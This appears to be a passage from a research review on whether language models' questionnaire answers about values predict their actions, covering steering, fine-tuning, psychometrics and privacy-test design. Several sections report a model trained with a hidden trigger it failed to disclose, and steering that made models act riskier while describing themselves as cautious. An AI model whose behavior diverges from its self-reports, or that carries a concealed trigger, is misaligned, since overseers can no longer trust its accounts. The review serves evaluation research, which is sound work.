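A developer who steers a model needs to measure both its answers and its actions before and after steering. In Webb and Sheeran's experiments on people, behavior changed a little over half as much as intentions did. Experiments on language models have no such typical result. Answers and actions changed together in some experiments, only one changed in others, and in one experiment researchers deliberately moved them in opposite directions.

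### Personas and trait descriptions

Song and colleagues told seven open models to answer as one of eight kinds of person, such as a woman or someone with right-wing views. They measured Schwartz's ten values in each model with and without the persona, using the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) and the probabilities of prewritten replies to users. They then checked whether the shifts resembled the differences between the same groups of people in the European Social Survey, which also asks about these values.

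The team compared the patterns by their cosine similarity. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the changes in a model's ten values and y₁ to y₁₀ are the corresponding differences for a group of people, the formula is:

cosine = (x₁y₁ + … + x₁₀y₁₀) / √((x₁² + … + x₁₀²)(y₁² + … + y₁₀²))

The result is +1 when the two patterns are identical apart from their size, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated.

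| Persona | Questionnaire shift and human difference | Reply shift and human difference |
|---|---|---|
| Male | .68 | −.59 |
| Female | .06 | .62 |
| Aged 20–39 | .95 | −.26 |
| Aged 80 or older | .89 | .05 |
| Right-wing | .70 | −.69 |
| Left-wing | .86 | .65 |
| No university education | .53 | −.40 |
| University education | .10 | .35 |
| Average | .60 | −.03 |

The personas shifted the questionnaire answers in much the same pattern as the differences between the human groups. They also changed the replies, but not in that pattern. Relative to the spread among the ten values in the unsteered profile, the questionnaire answers shifted by .67 and the replies by .37. The human groups differ by only .20, so the questionnaire answers exaggerated the group differences more than threefold.

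The signs in the last column suggest that both gender personas moved the replies toward the female pattern, and both political personas moved them toward the left-wing pattern. Men's values differ from the population average in roughly the opposite way to women's, so a shift away from the male pattern is a shift toward the female one. Perhaps any persona changes a model's replies in much the same way. Comparing the male persona directly with the female one, instead of comparing each with no persona, would remove this common effect and might reveal a smaller difference that does follow the human pattern. The survey's figures also come from questionnaire answers, so they may be a poor guide to how the same groups would reply to a friend's problem.

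*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the study that used matched questions based on the theory of planned behavior, tested models with 30 personas chosen for diversity rather than to push any of the tested behaviors in a particular direction. The personas made the models' self-reports more consistent between the two kinds of session, raising that correlation by .14 on average. But when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, personas did not restore the link between answers and behavior in any model that had lost it. The average correlation for sycophancy rose only from −.07 to .09, and the one for honesty fell from .53 to .38. In Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, the two models that had kept a clear link without personas, the link weakened but remained.

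These correlations can also depend largely on a model's fixed preference for one of the two named strategies, so they are weak evidence of whether the characters who claimed to be more cautious also turned over fewer cards.

A prompt that names a trait allows a sharper test because it implies which way the behavior should change. Han and colleagues told 12 models to be agreeable and tested them for sycophancy. They also told the models to be self-regulated and measured their risk-taking in the card game. They worded each prompt in three ways, then calculated how well a model's scores predicted whether a run had included the trait prompt. When self-rated agreeableness was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the run had included the prompt were 37 to 81 times as high, depending on the wording. For sycophancy, the factor was 0.95 to 1.4. For risk-taking, it was 0.87 to 1.2 and never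 statistically significant.

Those factors measure how easily the prompt can be detected from the scores, not how far the scores moved. Instruction-tuned models give nearly the same self-ratings in every run, so even a modest shift would stand out. Still, the prompts had little effect on behavior, even in the card game, where questions about a gain-seeking strategy had a large effect. A description of a self-regulated character doesn't specify a number of cards, and an agreeable character doesn't have to abandon its moral judgment when a user disagrees.

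### Traits in social media posts

Trait prompts worked much better in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). The prompts combined 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to set one Big Five trait at a time to one of nine levels. Pairing each of these 45 settings with each of 50 short biographies made 2,250 prompts. Under each prompt, four models, including GPT-4o and the largest Llama 2, completed a 300-item personality inventory and separately wrote social media posts. A program then estimated personality from the posts.

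The questionnaire scores and the ratings of the posts correlated at .67 on average, compared with .38 in an earlier study of people. The average rank correlation between the trait level in the prompt and the ratings ranged from .68 to .82, depending on the model. The prompt changed both the answers and the posts, and priming by the questionnaire can't explain these results because the models wrote the posts without seeing their answers.

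The comparison with people flatters the models, however. The prompts covered everything from extremely low to extremely high levels of each trait, and a wider range of scores produces a higher correlation. If the spread of scores becomes u times as wide and nothing else about the relation changes, a correlation of r becomes:

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A spread 2.2 times as wide would be enough to raise a correlation of .38 to .67, and prompts for extreme personalities could easily widen the spread that much.

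Social media posts are also closer to self-reports than card games are, since people often use them to describe their feelings. When Serapio-García and colleagues prompted Google's Flan-PaLM to be extremely neurotic, words such as "depressed," "stressed" and "nervous" were among the most common in its posts. This change in behavior matters to a company that offers a chatbot with a personality, but it doesn't show whether the same prompt would make a model more cautious with a customer's money.

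### Instructions to follow a ranking of values

Developers can also tell a model which values to put first. Mahajan and colleagues tested this with each model's own ranking of 16 values, based on what it had said when it could also answer "equal" or "depends." They put the ranking in the system prompt and repeated the dilemmas. The model's stated values stayed fixed in this test, so the prompt only had to bring its choices closer to them. Agreement between the two rose modestly in a few small models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but fell in many others, including the Claude models.

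The prompts may have failed partly because they were more definite than the models' own statements. The models had given many neutral answers, yet each prompt ranked all 16 values in strict order. A model that had declined to choose between privacy and creativity would read that one outranked the other. Where a model's choices already matched its statements well, the prompt could reduce the match more than it could improve it.

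The length of the list may matter too. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025), which Mahajan and colleagues cite, Andy Liu and colleagues found that system prompts improved alignment by about 23% with a set of three values but by only about 4% with a set of six. Ranking three values settles 3 possible conflicts between pairs, ranking six settles 15, and ranking 16 settles 120. Liu's two sets contained different values, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh also got better results from a prompt with the two most relevant values than from one with a user's full profile.

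The effect of an instruction can also wear off during a conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward one of two opposing values while a second model played a user who supported the same value or its opposite. They tracked the values over ten turns with a probe, a formula that estimates from a model's activations which values its text expresses. When a system prompt told the largest Llama model to favor power and the user argued for universalism, the model drifted toward universalism by 1.53 units on the probe's standardized scale between the first and last turns. It drifted by 0.80 units when the user argued for universalism and the model was not steered.

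Liscio and colleagues' result creates a problem for anyone comparing a model's questionnaire answers with its actions, though they used neither kind of test themselves. If a developer gives her assistant a questionnaire at the start of a conversation and tests its behavior twenty messages later, the results may differ only because the steering has faded.

### What training changes

Instruction tuning changes what a model says about its values, even though it isn't aimed at a single value. Song and colleagues compared four base models before and after instruction tuning. Questionnaire scores for prosocial tendencies rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the corresponding scores from the models' replies rose in seven and fell in five.

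The tuning changed the values expressed in the replies in similar ways across all four pairs of models, with a mean cosine of .78 between pairs. But these changes did not match the changes in the same models' questionnaire answers (mean cosine −.10).

Part of the change in answers seems to depend on how obvious the questions are. The value that a PVQ item measured accounted for 42% of the variance in the ratings in the base models and 61% in the tuned models. When the team rewrote the items to make their subjects less obvious, the figure was 45% both before and after tuning. Tuning had a smaller effect on the rewritten items in all four pairs, though four pairs are too few for firm conclusions (p = .06).

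Base models' answers to questionnaires are also unreliable. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the Llama 2 base models' scores on two Big Five inventories were almost uncorrelated, while the correlations for the chat-tuned versions were about .60 to .80. If a base model's answers are mostly noise, so is much of the apparent change after tuning, which would pull the cosine toward zero. But the base models' answers in Song and colleagues' study weren't random, since the 42% of variance that the values explained is well above the 23% expected by chance.

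Training a model on the behavior itself has given very different results. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions. When asked about their predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, although nobody had trained them to describe themselves.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, reproduced this result with Google's Gemma 3. (This is Atticus Wang, not the Wang who tested models for privacy leaks.) They trained the model to take either the risky or the safe option in many invented scenarios, without labeling the options as such. The model then described itself as risky or safe, in line with its training. Fine-tuning had much the same effect as adding one fixed direction to the model's activations. Training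 such a direction from scratch, while leaving the model's parameters unchanged, also changed how the model described itself.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found the same for other behaviors. When asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", models trained to write insecure code gave answers that fit this training about 85% of the time. But the effect was limited to the subject of the training. A direction learned from risky choices produced matching answers about code only about 20% of the time.

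A study by Plunkett and colleagues, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), makes it less likely that a model trained on risky choices merely learns to produce the word "risk" more often. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using random weights for how much each attribute of an option should count. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have inferred them from general knowledge about AI models or people.

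Even this kind of training doesn't always make self-reports accurate. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model learned this almost perfectly, but it did worse than the untrained model on questions about whether it had such a trigger. A developer can therefore change an assistant's behavior in certain situations without the change showing in its answers, although Betley and colleagues had better results with their own models.

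### Nine ways to build a direction for risk

Activation steering allows a clean comparison because the researcher can add the same direction at the same strength during a questionnaire and during a task. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. The models played the card game and a balloon game, in which each pump adds to the reward but may burst the balloon. In separate sessions, they completed the Big Five Inventory (BFI), scored for the personality profile associated with risk-taking in people, and DOSPERT, a questionnaire about willingness to engage in risky activities.

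The team built directions in nine ways, which fall into four families. For most, it subtracted the average activations for a risk-averse text from those for a risk-seeking one. For the "own choices" family, it instead compared the model's activations in games where the model tended to take more risk with those in games where it tended to take less.

Any disturbance of a model's activations changes its output somewhat. The researchers therefore measured the difference between adding and subtracting each direction, and divided it by the standard deviation of that difference for random directions. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 of these units from the average for random directions. The median effects were:

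| Source of the direction | Example | Effect on behavior | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (2 ways) | "Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 on the BFI, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| Own choices (2 ways) | Games where the model took more or less risk | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions (3 ways) | "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles (2 ways) | "outgoing, energetic, sociable" | 0.4 | 8.9 |

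Steering directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking person passed the threshold for changing answers in 31 of 40 cases, across five methods, four models and two games, but passed the threshold for changing behavior in none. Directions built from the model's own choices passed the threshold for behavior in all 16 cases and barely affected the answers. Only task instructions regularly changed both. Making the directions up to eight times as strong did not change this pattern, and the methods ranked similarly when the researchers used prompts instead of directions.

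Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had found something similar in Gemma 2. A direction based on words for risk and safety hardly changed the model's choices between gambles, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000. A direction based on 3,000 of the model's earlier choices changed its choices in the intended way, and so did one based on the sure amount the model said it would accept instead of each gamble. Those amounts were stated answers, not choices, but they concerned specific gambles. This suggests that the first direction failed because it was too general, not because it came from words.

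### Surface cues and separate directions

Task instructions seem to be the exception, since they changed both answers and behavior. But an instruction to flip as many cards as possible conveys large quantity as well as risk, so a direction built from it might simply make the model produce larger numbers.

To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions for surface cues, such as quantities, task wording and response format, and removed them from the steering directions. If v is a steering direction and q is a cue's direction with length 1, then removing the cue gives v − (v · q)q, where v · q measures how much of q is in v. After this removal, task instructions kept about 65% of their effect on answers but only 32% of their effect on behavior, and the remaining effect on behavior never passed the threshold.

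The test may be too strict for these games. In the card game, taking risks means turning over more cards, so removing "more" also removes part of the intended instruction. However, the directions from models' own choices kept 74% of their effect on behavior, so a direction can change behavior in these games without relying mainly on the quantity cues.

The directions that changed behavior were also nearly orthogonal to those that changed answers, so moving along one involves almost no movement along the other. Each direction kept between 92% and 102% of its effect after the researchers removed everything it shared with the directions for the other outcome. But answers and actions still seem to share some later processing, because the effects fell much further when the researchers removed the same components from the model's activations at every layer, instead of only from the steering direction.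 That processing may involve risk, or just the production of a numerical answer.

Because the directions barely overlap, the team could combine them to control answers and behavior separately. A rough calculation from the medians in the table shows how. Suppose that one direction changes behavior by 42.1 and answers by 1.8, another changes behavior by 0.4 and answers by 8.9, and their effects simply add. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, scaled back to the original length, contains about 71% of each:

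| Mixture | Effect on behavior | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| First direction plus second | .71 × (42.1 + 0.4) ≈ 30 | .71 × (1.8 + 8.9) ≈ 8 |
| First direction minus second | .71 × (42.1 − 0.4) ≈ 30 | .71 × (1.8 − 8.9) ≈ −5 |

With the second mixture, the model takes more risks while describing itself as more cautious. Adding the two directions moved answers and behavior the same way in 91% of cases. Reversing the direction for answers moved them in opposite ways in 77% of cases overall and in at least 69% for every model. These percentages count only the sign of each change, not its size. The researchers also chose directions with strong effects on one outcome and weak effects on the other, which made it easier to move the two outcomes in opposite ways.

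The result can be worrying even if no developer would do this deliberately. If a small change inside the model can shift its answers and behavior independently, a higher privacy score after some other change is not by itself evidence of fewer leaks. But the experiment covers only risk-taking, and only in single decisions by fairly small models.

### Method, match or kind of task

The steering method explains little of the difference between these studies. Prompts changed self-reports and social media posts together but barely changed sycophancy or play in the card game. Training on risky choices changed self-descriptions to match, whereas instruction tuning changed answers and replies in unrelated ways. Results differed even among studies that added a single direction. The direction that Wang and colleagues trained on risky choices also changed how the model described itself, but the ones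 that Kocielnik and colleagues built from models' own choices hardly did.

Differences in the variety of examples probably explain much of that last conflict. Wang and colleagues used many scenarios that had little in common except risk, so a general direction for risk would fit them all. Kocielnik and colleagues built each direction from a single game, and only 7% of its effect on behavior carried over to the other game. That direction may have represented a way of playing the game rather than a taste for risk. Directions built from choices in dozens of unrelated tasks might change self-reports too.

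Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a link between answers and behavior that is weak in the original model. Wang and colleagues' results point to a simpler explanation, because adding a single direction changed the model's self-description. The model may already have a general representation of risk that affects both its choices and its answers, and training on varied examples may find it. However, the method used to produce a direction doesn't reliably indicate how general that direction is. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, compared several methods of steering models toward Schwartz's values. Some methods produced directions arranged partly like his circle of values, while others steered about as well even though their directions showed almost no such arrangement.

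An explanation based on how closely the steering, the question and the act match fits more of the evidence. Betley and colleagues trained models on risky decisions and asked them about such decisions. Serapio-García and colleagues described a broad trait and looked for it in a broad sample of writing. Han and colleagues also described a broad trait, but tested it with one narrow task. Under the principle of compatibility, the developer's instruction to put privacy before convenience should raise scores on a general privacy questionnaire more reliably than it keeps a medical appointment out of one email. An instruction to leave medical details out of replies applies directly to that act, but the assistant might still disclose a customer's address.

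Poorly matched measures can't explain every gap between a model's answers and its actions. Mahajan and colleagues used the same 16 values in the prompt, the statements and the dilemmas, and agreement still often fell. Song and colleagues measured the same ten values in questionnaires and in replies, and tuning changed them differently. Kocielnik and colleagues left an important comparison untested, because neither of their questionnaires mentioned cards or balloons. A model steered by its own choices might have answered differently if asked how many cards it intended to turn over.

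The kind of task may also matter. A persona describes how someone talks, which is most of what a model needs to write a post but little help in deciding when to stop turning over cards. The existing studies can't separate this explanation from how closely the questions matched the acts, because the studies of posts and the studies of games also used different models, prompts and measures. A researcher could give the same models one prompt describing a reckless person, then have them write posts and play the card game. If only the posts became reckless, she could add a sentence to the prompt about taking risks with the cards. If the models then played differently, that would suggest the original prompt was too general, while no change would suggest that their play is hard to influence.

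## Which assumptions of the human research fail for language models?

Researchers who compare a language model's answers with its actions have taken most of their methods from psychology. Psychologists rarely had to state the assumptions behind these methods, for example that each questionnaire is filled out by one person whose attitudes will be much the same next week. Some of these assumptions are only partly true of language models, and others are false.

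### Who counts as one respondent?

Most of the human studies calculated the correlation (r) across people. With language models, the researcher has to choose what counts as a respondent. It could be a model, a persona, a version of the prompt, or a single run with its own random seed (a number that fixes the randomness in the output), and each choice gives a different correlation.

Suppose a researcher gives three models a privacy questionnaire four times each, and counts how many of 20 private details each run leaves out of its emails. In this invented table, the first number in each cell is the questionnaire score and the second is the number of details left out:

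| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average | r across the model's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 8 | 3, 10 | 4, 8 | 4, 10 | 3.5, 9 | 0 |
| B | 4, 11 | 4, 13 | 5, 11 | 5, 13 | 4.5, 12 | 0 |
| C | 5, 14 | 5, 16 | 6, 14 | 6, 16 | 5.5, 15 | 0 |

Across the three models' averages, r is 1.00, so a company could use the questionnaire to pick the most discreet model. Within each model, r is 0, because runs with higher scores protect no more details than runs with lower ones. A developer who has already chosen model B therefore has no evidence that raising its score would reduce leaks. Treating all 12 runs as separate respondents gives an r of .79, which matches neither the correlation between models nor the correlation within them.

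The data in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* contain two real cases of this kind. Neuroticism scores predicted which models took less risk in the card game but had almost no weight within each model. The intention to sort words without bias showed the reverse pattern, with a weight of −.63 within models and only −.03 between them.

People can show the same discrepancy. Fast typists often make fewer errors than slow ones, but any one typist makes more errors when she speeds up. With language models, however, researchers can create as many respondents as they like, and some kinds are more stable than others. The card game study compared openness scores from separate conversations and found that they were almost uncorrelated (.01) when the runs shared a seed, randomness setting and system prompt, but correlated at .61 when they shared a persona. A persona is therefore more like a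 lasting respondent than a seed is, but a correlation across personas shows how consistently a model plays different characters, which may not be what a developer wants to know.

Psychologists calibrate a questionnaire on a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that nobody has settled what the population is when the respondents are whole language models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few base models, so counting each as an independent respondent would ignore how closely related they are.

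### Does the attitude exist before the question?

Psychologists disagree about whether people store their attitudes in memory. Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, describes an attitude as a link in memory between an object and an evaluation, such as the link between cockroaches and disgust. A strong link brings the evaluation to mind as soon as the person encounters the object, but a weak one may not, and for many objects there is no link at all. A college basketball fan has stored evaluations of dozens of teams and coaches, while someone indifferent to the sport has almost none.

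Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, argues that people form an evaluation when they need one, from whatever comes to mind. Their answers are stable when the same things come to mind each time, and predict behavior when similar things come to mind as people act. This would explain why attitudes and behavior agree more closely when researchers measure both in the same session. It also fits an experiment in which people had more negative automatic reactions to the same photographs of Black faces when the background was an urban street than when it was a church. Fazio objects that people need to learn from experience, and can do so efficiently only if they store their evaluations. Schwarz doubts that any experiment could settle whether people "have" or "construct" attitudes, and thinks the choice depends on which account is simpler and more fruitful.

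Both accounts partly fit a language model. Its parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next, but it computes each answer afresh from those parameters and the text so far. Schwarz's account fits the sycophancy results, where self-reports predicted behavior within the same conversation but not in a separate one. It fits less easily with the finding that models trained on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking, in conversations that contained none of those choices. Training must have changed the parameters in a way that affected both the models' choices and their self-descriptions, although the change could be something the models use to construct an answer rather than a fully formed attitude.

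Behavior analysts, who explain actions by the circumstances in which they occur, go further than Schwarz. In a 1994 article whose abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *Attitude-behavior congruity, mindfulness, and self-focused attention*, Street argues that filling in an attitude scale is a behavior that takes place in an odd social setting and doesn't reflect a lasting disposition. If so, there is no reason to expect the same behavior in a setting that works differently. This view suits language models well, since their questionnaire answers and their emails are both just text. It also avoids asking whether the model "really" values privacy. But to predict behavior, the theory would have to specify in advance which features two settings must share for the same behavior to occur in both. A privacy questionnaire and a customer's email have almost no wording in common, and a developer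 needs to know whether that matters.

### Ratings that follow the question

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested whether a model's rating of its own state describes anything that was there before the question. They had eight models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, each hold 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every reply, they asked the model to rate how happy it was "right now" from 0 to 9, and separately how interested, focused and impulsive it was. They then removed the question and answer so that neither could affect the rest of the conversation.

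For each state they also built a probe from the model's activations. Martorell and Bianchi take no position on whether models feel anything, and a probe for happiness may just detect how cheerful the text is. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the rating was when the probe was one standard deviation higher, averaged over the models:

| When they read the probe | Range over the four states |
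|---|---|
| During the reply before the rating question | .02 to .11 |
| After the user's ordinary next message, with no rating question | −.02 to .04 |
| After the rating question, as the answer begins | .09 to .33 |

The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Over the ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the corresponding probe readings fell. In cases with a clear positive association, the probe accounted for 13.6% of the variance in ratings when the researchers read it after the question, but only 2.0% when they read it before. The sevenfold gap is approximate because the two percentages come from partly different combinations of model and state.

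Asking the question also moved the probe, typically by 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. Both questions required a single-digit answer, so preparing to write a number, rather than a change in mood, may explain much of the movement.

Steering a model along the direction for a state did change its rating of that state as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But of the four probes, the one for the rated state was the most closely related to the rating in only nine combinations, and chance would give eight. A more sensitive test found that ratings were slightly more closely related to the matching probe than to the others. The models' ratings of themselves were also almost as closely related to their ratings of the user's state as to their ratings of "the assistant."

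These results don't generalize to all self-reports, for two reasons. The probe after the question uses activations from the same calculation that produces the rating, so it may partly detect the number the model is about to write. The study also concerns passing states, whereas a value should last. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a rating reflects something already present in the model. The ratings also did not follow the earlier state more closely in larger models.

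### Do the items measure the same thing?

A thermometer that reads two degrees too high for children but not for adults would make comparisons between them misleading. Psychologists look for a similar fault in questionnaires. They call a questionnaire measurement invariant if respondents with the same level of a trait give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. A common model of an answer is:

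X = α + λξ + ε

X is the answer to an item, and ξ is the respondent's true level of the trait. α is a baseline, λ (the loading) measures how strongly the trait affects the answer, and ε covers all other influences. Strict invariance requires α, λ and the distribution of ε to be the same in every group. A weaker form requires only λ to be the same.

In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues give the example of an item meant to measure openness, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, its standardized loading on openness was .60, so openness accounted for 36% of the variance in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was .25, or 6% of the variance, and the item was related almost as strongly to neuroticism (.24).

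Part of this difference could come from using runs of GPT-4 as the respondents. A standardized loading falls when the trait varies less, even if the item works the same way. If openness varied about a third as much among GPT-4's runs as among people, that alone would lower the loading from .60 to .25. The runs did vary little, and the team had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

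An earlier study by the same group, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), is more convincing because it used 100 personas to create variation. It gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2 chat model the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five inventory. People's answers to the items form five groups, one for each trait, but none of the models reproduced that pattern. The next table gives the average reliability of the five trait scores and the fit of two statistical models of how the items relate. A fit of 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least .95.

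| Respondents | Reliability | Fit, one factor per trait | Fit, three facets per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .78 | .55 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74 | .39 |
| Llama 2 | .94 | .49 | .61 |

Llama 2's answers had the highest reliability but the worst fit with one factor per trait. They agreed with each other, but not in the way the five-trait theory requires. However, the human answers also missed the usual standard for fit, and GPT-4's answers fit the one-factor version about as well as the human answers did. No model's answers fit well enough for a formal test of invariance, so Sühr and colleagues inferred from the poor fit and the missing pattern that invariance did not hold. In 2026, Contreras found a similar mix of high reliability and poor fit with the questionnaire written for language models, whose scales had a fit of no more than .65.

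The 2023 study also found that the models tended to agree with items regardless of content more than most people do, so a score might mean something different in a model. Personality inventories include pairs of opposites, such as items about being extraverted and being introverted. A respondent who answers 4 out of 5 to both gets a 4 for extraversion on the first and, after the researcher reverses the scale, a 2 on the second. The difference of 2 measures the tendency to agree. Among about a million people who had taken a 50-item test online, the average difference was close to zero. It was 0.6 for GPT-4, higher than for 89% of the people, and 1.5 for the other two models.

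A questionnaire that isn't invariant can still predict behavior. If a model's high "extraversion" score mostly reflects a habit of agreeing, the score might predict sycophancy quite well, even though it doesn't measure extraversion. But researchers need invariance to compare scores, as the developer in the opening example does when she treats 3.9 before her instruction and 5.4 after it as readings on the same scale. If the instruction also made the model more inclined to agree with statements, part of the rise is unrelated to privacy.

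### Experience and the cost of acting

People often form attitudes from direct experience, such as having their identity stolen after a data leak, and this experience can make their attitudes better predictors of behavior. A model answering a privacy questionnaire has read about leaks but has never been harmed by one. Sühr and colleagues suggest that traits such as anxiety and trust, which psychologists defined for beings with bodies and social lives, may be meaningless for models.

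A model's closest equivalent to experience is information about its own behavior, which it can get through training or in the prompt. In several experiments, fine-tuning on choices made models' self-descriptions more accurate. Showing models their own past results helped much less in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

A model can also rate privacy as important without a trade-off, so in Campbell's terms the questionnaire is a lower hurdle than the email.

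The extra difficulty of acting on a value, compared with endorsing it on a questionnaire, doesn't by itself explain correlations near zero, because a difficulty that was the same for every model would leave their ranking intact. The questionnaire ranks models less accurately when they differ in how strongly their training pushes them to be helpful. A researcher could test this by varying the difficulty. In one version of a task, the model could protect a customer's address by leaving out a line, and in another it would have to make five extra software calls. If the questionnaire ranked models well in the first version and badly in the second, difficulty would be a good explanation for the low correlations.

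### When behavior doesn't vary

Almost all the hotels LaPiere visited served his companions, so there was almost no variation in behavior for a questionnaire to predict. Such uniformity was unusual in research on people, but developers often try to produce it in language models. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, 99.7% of the runs that followed questions about independent judgment had the lowest possible sycophancy score.

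If a model refuses all of 300 randomly chosen requests for malware, its refusals don't vary, so they can't be correlated with its answers to a questionnaire. But the researcher can still be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than 1% of such requests. A questionnaire could add almost nothing to that. It could be useful only in less settled cases, such as a request that might come from either a security researcher or a criminal.

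Lack of variation can't excuse every failure, however, since the models Contreras tested clearly did differ in caution.

### Advantages of models as experimental subjects

Language models also allow experiments that psychologists can't run on people. Contreras collected about 258,000 answers from 25 models, asking every question in a new conversation. Unless the developer has given it a memory, a model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answers, so it can't repeat them to look consistent, the way a person asked the same question 30 times might.

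Researchers can study how a question affects a language model by continuing the same conversation with and without it. Martorell and Bianchi could do this with their rating question. Psychologists cannot observe the same student both after asking whether he intends to exercise and without having asked, so they have to compare groups, and the question–behavior effect is small enough that they dispute its size.

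Researchers can also make progress on the dispute between Fazio and Schwarz by testing models. They can change the preceding text while keeping a model's parameters fixed, or fine-tune the parameters while keeping the text fixed. Comparing the results would show whether the link between answers and actions lies in the parameters or only in the text. This wouldn't settle the question for people, and Schwarz could still argue that the parameters contain only the ingredients of an evaluation. But a developer would know whether to expect a questionnaire result to carry over to the next conversation.

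By intervening on a model's internals, researchers might answer an even older question, whether changing an attitude changes behavior. In the tanning trial, the researchers could randomly assign a booklet but not an attitude. Activation steering is more direct, but a steering direction may affect more than the attitude. When Martorell and Bianchi steered their two smallest Llama models along random directions, some ratings changed as much as they did along the intended one. Only four of the eight intended directions had a larger effect than all 20 random ones.

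Unlimited repetition has a statistical limit as well. Suppose that models differ in their average score with a standard deviation of 1, and that runs of the same model differ with a standard deviation of 2. With M models and R runs of each, the standard error of the average over models is:

√(1/M + 4/(M × R))

For 25 models with 30 runs each, it is .21. Increasing the runs to 3,000 per model lowers it only to .20, whereas testing 100 models with 30 runs each lowers it to .11. But researchers may struggle to find 100 models different enough to count as separate respondents.

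## How should a questionnaire for a steered model be written and tested?

Suppose the developer works for an online furniture shop whose assistant now answers emails and has access to customer records. She has told the assistant to put customers' privacy before convenience, and she wants a questionnaire that predicts how much a change like this affects the assistant's behavior. The shop and its figures are fictional.

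### Choosing the behavior

A courier emails an assistant to ask why a delivery failed. The customer's record contains a phone number, order history, payment problems and notes such as "in hospital on Tuesdays." The easiest reply is to paste in the whole record, but giving only a new delivery time would better protect the customer's privacy. Here the target is details the courier doesn't need, the action is including them in a reply, the context is a courier's email about a delivery, and the time is the assistant's first reply.

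It helps to be even more exact in questions about privacy. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes each transfer by the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and how it is sent. Changing any one of these can change whether sharing is acceptable. For example, a courier may need a customer's phone number, but a neighbor who emails about a misplaced parcel doesn't.

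If the developer only wants to claim that the assistant keeps hospital notes from couriers, that single act is the right criterion. "Privacy before convenience" covers far more, so she needs an index of several acts. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways in which an agent can take more data than its task requires. An agent might request every field of a patient's record when it needs two, load a full history when the user asked about today, or open a file marked confidential. The developer picks ten acts, some that involve looking up information and some that involve passing it on, and writes 40 tasks for each.

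The tasks have to give the assistant the information it needs to follow the instruction. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacySkills*, measured how often five models opened a confidential source, such as a private travel account, when a public page or the user could have supplied the same fact. An instruction to prefer the least intrusive source lowered the average rate only from 30.0% to 28.9%. Labels showing how intrusive each source was lowered it to 22.7%, and the instruction and labels together to about 15%. If the shop's records don't mark which fields are sensitive, the assistant may fail to follow the developer's instruction for a reason that has little to do with its values.

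She also has to decide how to count unfinished work, since an assistant that refuses every request leaks nothing. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a small Llama 3.2 model took unneeded data least often, in 7% of cases, but completed only 54% of its tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the rate among completed tasks. Counting only completed tasks can reverse a result. When Shao and colleagues told the model Zephyr to preserve privacy, its leak rate fell from 24.1% to 19.3%, but among replies that did what the user asked, it rose from 33.4% to 34.9%. The safest comparison uses only tasks that the assistant completes both with and without steering, because otherwise the two rates come from different tasks.

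Some tasks should require the assistant to share information, because otherwise the developer could mistake an unhelpful assistant for a discreet one. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) counts a reply as correct if it shares information when sharing is appropriate or withholds it when sharing is inappropriate. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o in a simulated company with customer records and found that it refused none of the single-message requests for confidential information. With confidentiality guidelines, it refused 34% of them, but its success on ordinary customer tasks fell from 12.2% to 9.5%. In longer conversations, it refused only 27% even with the guidelines, so the tests should also be about as long as the shop's real exchanges.

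### Writing the items

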